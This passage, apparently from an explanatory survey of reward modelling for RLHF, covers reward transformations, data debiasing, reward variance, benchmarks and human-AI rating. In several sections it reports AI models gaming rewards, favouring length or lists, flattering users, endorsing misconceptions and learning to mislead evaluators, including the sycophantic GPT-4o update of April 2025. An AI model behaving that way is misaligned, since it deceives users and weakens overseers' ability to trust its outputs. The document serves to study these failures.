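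Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99 per cent of the time, and another 99.9 per cent. The two answers are probably about equally good, and a learned rater can hardly tell them apart reliably. With a KL weight of 1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the second answer relative to the first by 10 using the raw score, but only by 1.01 using the transformed score.

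The transformation also limits how much reward the policy can gain from a rater's error. An answer rated equal to the reference gets log 0.5, or −0.69, and no answer can get more than zero, so overrating an answer can raise its reward at most 0.69 above that of an answer rated equal to the reference. But a trick that raises a poor answer's rating to the reference's level can still increase the reward by a large amount.

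For helpful dialogue, the researchers set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". They trained PaLM 2 XXS with PPO against T5-base raters. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence they tested, according to both a T5-XXL judge and a prompted PaLM 2.

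The policies also showed less of the list-writing habit that ensembles had failed to stop, and they told users to see a doctor, lawyer or therapist less often. Flattening the scores without subtracting a reference made the results worse, presumably because a score of zero means something different on every prompt. Subtracting a reference without flattening the scores made no difference.

The same formula helps when developers combine raters for different qualities. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 99 per cent on harmlessness. The raw scores add up to the same total for both answers, but the transformed scores add up to a higher total for the balanced answer. If the two judgements are independent for a given answer, the transformed total is the logarithm of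 the probability that the answer is good on both counts, and this probability is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the other.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) used a similar curve from economics, where each extra loaf of bread is worth less to someone who already has plenty, in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They transformed only the harmlessness score, then added the unchanged helpfulness score. In the version that worked best, they replaced a harmlessness score r above zero with log(r + 1) and doubled a score below zero. Raising the harmlessness score from 3 to 4 then adds 0.22 to the reward, while raising it from −4 to −3 adds 2.

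The policy and both raters were Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. A larger Gemma model compared the resulting policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the plain sum of scores. Excluding ties, it preferred the resulting policy's answers 75 per cent of the time for harmlessness and 52 per cent for helpfulness. If a tie counts as half a win, the harmlessness figure falls to 61 per cent.

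Most of this improvement didn't come from flattening the high scores. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the flattening, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they instead stopped doubling the low scores, helpfulness dropped sharply because the policy avoided answering. Their result is stronger evidence for heavier penalties on harmful answers than for a cap on the scores of good ones.

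### Removing the cues from the training data

Combining raters doesn't remove an error that all of them learned from the same data, so some researchers change the data. If the preferred answer is longer in 80 per cent of the pairs, a rater can be 80 per cent accurate just by choosing the longer answer. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Google DeepMind, makes this shortcut less useful by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

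Take the beach post again. The researchers would add two kinds of examples:

- A summary of the beach post against a summary of some other post. The beach summary wins, even if it is shorter and even if people had rejected it in its original pair.
- Two summaries of other posts. Neither has anything to do with the beach, so the label is a tie, however much they differ in length or formatting.

A rater that only counted tokens would get many of these wrong. The method needs no new human labels, and developers don't have to know in advance which cues the rater might rely on. Earlier methods such as ODIN, which splits the reward into one part for length and one for quality, deal only with cues that someone has already identified.

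The researchers trained Gemma-2-9b-it as a rater that compares two answers. Training on the extra pairs raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. A policy trained with this rater won 52.5 per cent of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 33.5 per cent with the rater trained without those pairs. But they trained both policies with DPO, so it isn't clear how reliable the rater would remain in a long run of online reinforcement learning.

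The method also has a gap, because every added pair includes at least one answer to the wrong prompt. A flexible network might learn to check the topic first and then still prefer the longer of two relevant answers. This shortcut would do harm during training, when nearly all of the policy's answers are relevant. The AlpacaEval result suggests that the rater's preference for length weakened in practice, but the added pairs don't guarantee this.

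Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use training pairs that address this problem more directly. They ask a language model which qualities matter in an answer, such as factuality or relevance, and have answers rewritten to change one quality at a time. These pairs teach the rater to respond to each quality separately. Other pairs differ mainly in superficial features and are labelled as ties, which teaches the rater to ignore those features. The method doesn't require a list of superficial features, but it depends on the language model to identify the right qualities. The rater gets no extra training on any quality the language model omits.

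## What agreement with human raters does and does not show

The usual test of a rater is how often it picks the answer that people picked. Even very high agreement does not show that the rater will train a good policy or that people picked the right answer.

### A more accurate rater that trained a worse policy

In the experiment where Lee and colleagues varied only the labelling prompt, the more accurate of the two reward models produced the policy that people liked less:

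| Prompt for the labeller | Labels that matched human choices | Reward model's accuracy | Comparisons its policy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 76.1% | 77.9% | 41% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 59% |

The figures in the first two columns come from different test pairs, so they can't be compared. With only one pair of policies, chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, a developer who had chosen a reward model by accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

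A third reward model, trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels, was only 66.4 per cent accurate but still produced a useful policy. Lee and colleagues concluded that the real test of a reward model is to run the reinforcement learning and have people judge the resulting policy.

### Telling the policy's own answers apart

Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose one rater gives four summaries of the beach post 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.84, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.76. Both rank the summaries the same way, so they are equally accurate. But the second rater's advantages, measured from the shared average of 0.8, are a tenth as large, so each update moves the policy about a tenth as far.

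If the second rater compressed all its scores equally, the developer could fix this by multiplying them by ten. A rater that uses most of its range on answers the policy never writes is harder to correct. It might give gibberish −3 and a summary of the wrong post −1, but give nearly equal scores to the competent summaries that the policy does write. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would widen those small gaps but also magnify any noise in them.

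Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation with the reward variance:

Var = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

Here y and y′ are two answers that the policy writes independently to the prompt x. If the four summaries are equally likely, the variance is 0.085 for the first rater and 0.00085 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time that policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, need to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 100 makes the bound about 4.6 times as long. It holds for increases in true quality as well as in the rater's own score, however accurate the rater is.

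To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs. Some pairs contained the starting policy's own answers, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, labelled all the pairs and stood in for true quality. The team also made a sixth rater that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. All the scores were on a common scale:

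| Rater | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Although the squeezed rater was perfectly accurate, training with it raised true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate raters. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, an imperfect rater even worked better than ArmoRM itself.

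After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. These figures come from a handful of raters, one of them built to be both accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more in longer runs. With an imperfect rater, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall because of reward hacking. Raters that did well on UltraFeedback answers but badly on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause hacking. Training the rater on the policy's own answers therefore helps, because it raises both the variance and the accuracy of its rewards on the answers it will score.

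The best rater also depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and no single reward model was best for every policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance across all the policies. Policies trained with it gained the most on its own score, but their true quality didn't rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

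### Mistakes that speed training up

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same Princeton group, show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some mistakes are harmless and others help.

Their argument starts from the fact that a policy learns fastest from answers it already writes often. In the simplest version of their model, the push towards an answer equals the answer's probability times its advantage. Suppose a policy writes an excellent summary 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 30 per cent of the time and a bad one otherwise, and that the true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.44, so the advantages are 1.44 for the excellent summary and 1.24 for the mediocre one. The push is therefore 0.014 towards the excellent summary and 0.372 towards the mediocre one, about 26 times as strong.

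The policy therefore writes more and more mediocre summaries. Once it writes almost nothing else, its answers all score about the same, and training nearly stops. If a rater wrongly gave the mediocre summary −1, training would reinforce only the excellent one, and the policy would shift directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

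The same mechanism makes some moderate errors harmful. A rater that gives a common bad answer a middling score can stall training at that answer, even if it scores the best answer higher. If an answer isn't among the best, an error in its score matters little when the policy rarely writes it or when the mistaken score is below the policy's average.

The proofs cover a single prompt and a very simple kind of policy, but an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B produced the expected stalling. Each prompt included two instructions that a program could check, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could leave the policy following only the easy one. With an all-or-nothing reward, it learned both. In some cases with the same imbalance, however, the policy learned both instructions from partial rewards and failed to learn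 them from all-or-nothing ones.

### What benchmark scores predict

Most benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, so they don't show how far apart a reward model scores the policy's answers or how much harm different errors do. This problem was already visible in 2024, when *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

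*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the rater has to pick one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. About 70 per cent of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots, which makes it less likely that a rater has trained on them. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The best reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

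One part of the benchmark measures the size of the gaps between scores. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good rater should score them all close together and well above any wrong answer. Otherwise, training might push the policy from "green" to "red" as strongly as it pushes the policy away from a wrong answer.

Scores like these predict the results of best-of-n selection better than those of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that they correlate strongly with best-of-n results. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores made better selections for a 13-billion-parameter model on code and mathematics. This makes sense because best-of-n uses only the rater's ranking of the responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate rater is always the best choice for best-of-n, which isn't true of policy gradient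 training.

Malik and colleagues call their benchmark a helpful signal for PPO, provided the rater is built on a model from the same lineage as the policy. Otherwise, the results can get much worse. A developer who downloads the top-scoring reward model may therefore end up with a worse policy than one who picks a lower-scoring one from the policy's lineage.

Shang and colleagues ran a broader test, training each of four policies (1 to 3 billion parameters) three times with each of 13 reward models. They measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, which should have made prediction easier, but the correlation between accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the gain better,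 but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. They again used ArmoRM to measure true quality, though the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the policies.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate with policy performance much more strongly than other benchmarks' scores do, for both best-of-n and PPO, but this is its developers' own assessment. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still describes the relationship between accuracy and policy performance as poorly understood. The most defensible approach is to use a benchmark to shortlist reward models, then do a short training run with each.

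### When people prefer the worse answer

Even a rater that predicted people's choices perfectly and distinguished well between the policy's answers would still reward answers that flatter or mislead people, because people choose such answers.

Suppose two policies each answer half of a set of hard questions correctly. Human raters have a few minutes per question and accept 90 per cent of both policies' correct answers. They also accept 40 per cent of the first policy's wrong answers and 65 per cent of the second's, because the second's arguments are more convincing. The first policy's approval rate is then 65 per cent and the second's is about 78 per cent. An automated rater that agreed perfectly with these human raters would give the second policy more reward even though it is correct no more often, and reinforcement learning would make that policy's arguments even more convincing.

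Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, gets into the reward in the same way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful dialogue data, which Lee and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues also used. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed, for instance in truthfulness or in agreement with the user's views. The team then fitted a statistical model to find which differences predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, although people also favoured truthful answers.

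Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored an answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. It did better when the correction included a helpful explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher about 45 per cent of the time. People usually preferred the explained correction, but they also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

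Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage or a programming problem was correct. After RLHF, people accepted the models' answers more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

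The size of that effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The general argument still holds, since a policy gains reward from any error that its raters can't detect, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such errors.

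### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the new version had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI said it had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Together, the changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

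The checks before release also relied heavily on approval. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the company released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

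Later research suggests that more approval data of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

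A rater can help reduce sycophancy if developers train or prompt it to look for sycophantic answers. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used those scores as a training reward. In early measurements, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. These figures are OpenAI's own and depend on its definition of sycophancy.

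### Dividing the work by the rater's confidence

If people's judgements contain errors, developers can try to improve the judgements before training a rater on them. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind have studied two ways to do this. In what they call rater assistance, a model helps a person to judge. In hybridization, the person and the model judge separately and a rule decides whose verdict to use.

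Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both on factual accuracy, which has clearer right answers than preferences do. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users. Carefully selected human raters supplied the reference labels, so "correct" here means agreement with better human judgement.

The AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became its rating, and the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict became its confidence. The team recruited the human raters through Prolific, an online research site, and didn't select them for skill at checking facts.

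The AI rater was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of about five people per sentence. Agreement with people is a poor target for a rater that is more accurate than they are. With only two possible verdicts, the gap in accuracy means that the rater must disagree with the majority on at least 7 per cent of the sentences, and training it to agree more closely would eventually make it less accurate.

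People were nevertheless better on the sentences where the AI rater was unsure. Its confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences, about 15 per cent of the total. On those, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human majority 71.3 per cent. When the team used the human verdict for those 280 and the AI verdict for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. They chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that gave the best overall result on this same set of sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

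The method worked because the AI rater's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and because people didn't find the same sentences equally hard.

### Helping people without misleading them

An assistant is most useful if people can use its work without copying its mistakes, but earlier results on whether they can were mixed. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a model that criticises answers. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers described the two ways this can go wrong: people follow the assistant when it is mistaken, or ignore it when it is right.

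Jain and colleagues gave nine groups different parts of the AI rater's output and left a tenth group without help. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the unassisted group was right 69.3 per cent of the time. Only one version clearly helped, raising accuracy to 73.3 per cent. It showed the search results and selected quotations but no reasoning or verdict.

When the AI rater's verdict was right, showing people its reasoning and verdict along with the evidence raised their accuracy to about 85 per cent, from 71.3 per cent without help. When the verdict was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have alone. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy to 79.3 per cent when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, in the style of a debate, neither helped nor hurt.

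In a further round, several people rated each uncertain sentence with the evidence available. Using their majority verdicts raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, from 89.3 per cent in the first round. Part of that gain may be due to practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

With practice, unassisted individuals improved from 75.1 per cent accuracy on all the sentences in the first round to 82.7 per cent in the last. By then, evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the work still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3 per cent. An assistant that suits beginners may therefore need changes after a few weeks, while dividing the work seems likely to stay useful for longer.

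Neither method can replace the reward model inside a training run. In Lee and colleagues' Reddit experiment, sending 15 per cent of the policy's summaries to people would have required about 140,000 human judgements and a pause at nearly every step. Both methods suit collecting labels before training and evaluation afterwards. Jain and colleagues didn't train a policy, so it isn't known how much a gain of two or four points in label accuracy would improve one.

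### Scattered errors and repeated ones

Human ratings are noisy because people get tired, read instructions differently and sometimes click the wrong button. A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score throughout training, which makes the model easier to test and its results easier to reproduce.

However, the kind of error often matters more than the number. In the factuality study, a vote among about five people raised accuracy by 5.5 points, which means many of each person's mistakes weren't shared by the others. A reward model trained on many people's labels can average out such mistakes to some extent. The AI rater's label for each sentence already combined 50 votes, so the remaining errors were mostly ones it would repeat. A reward model that overrates a certain kind of answer does so on every prompt where that kind of answer appears.

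Dividing the work by confidence doesn't catch these errors. Going by the published figures, the AI rater was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences assigned to it. Giving all of those sentences to people would have produced more errors, since their majority verdicts were right on about 82 per cent of them, compared with about 92 per cent for the AI rater. A spot check by experts could at least reveal a repeated error before a policy is trained on it.

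Jain and colleagues also expect people to remain necessary because values change and because people are, by definition, more accurate than any AI about human preferences. A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues objects that this second reason holds only for easy questions. People give different answers in different contexts, and they sometimes disagree with their earlier answers when asked about them. Someone may pick the flattering reply in a quick comparison, which is all the preference pair records, and still say, if asked, that they don't want an assistant that flatters them.
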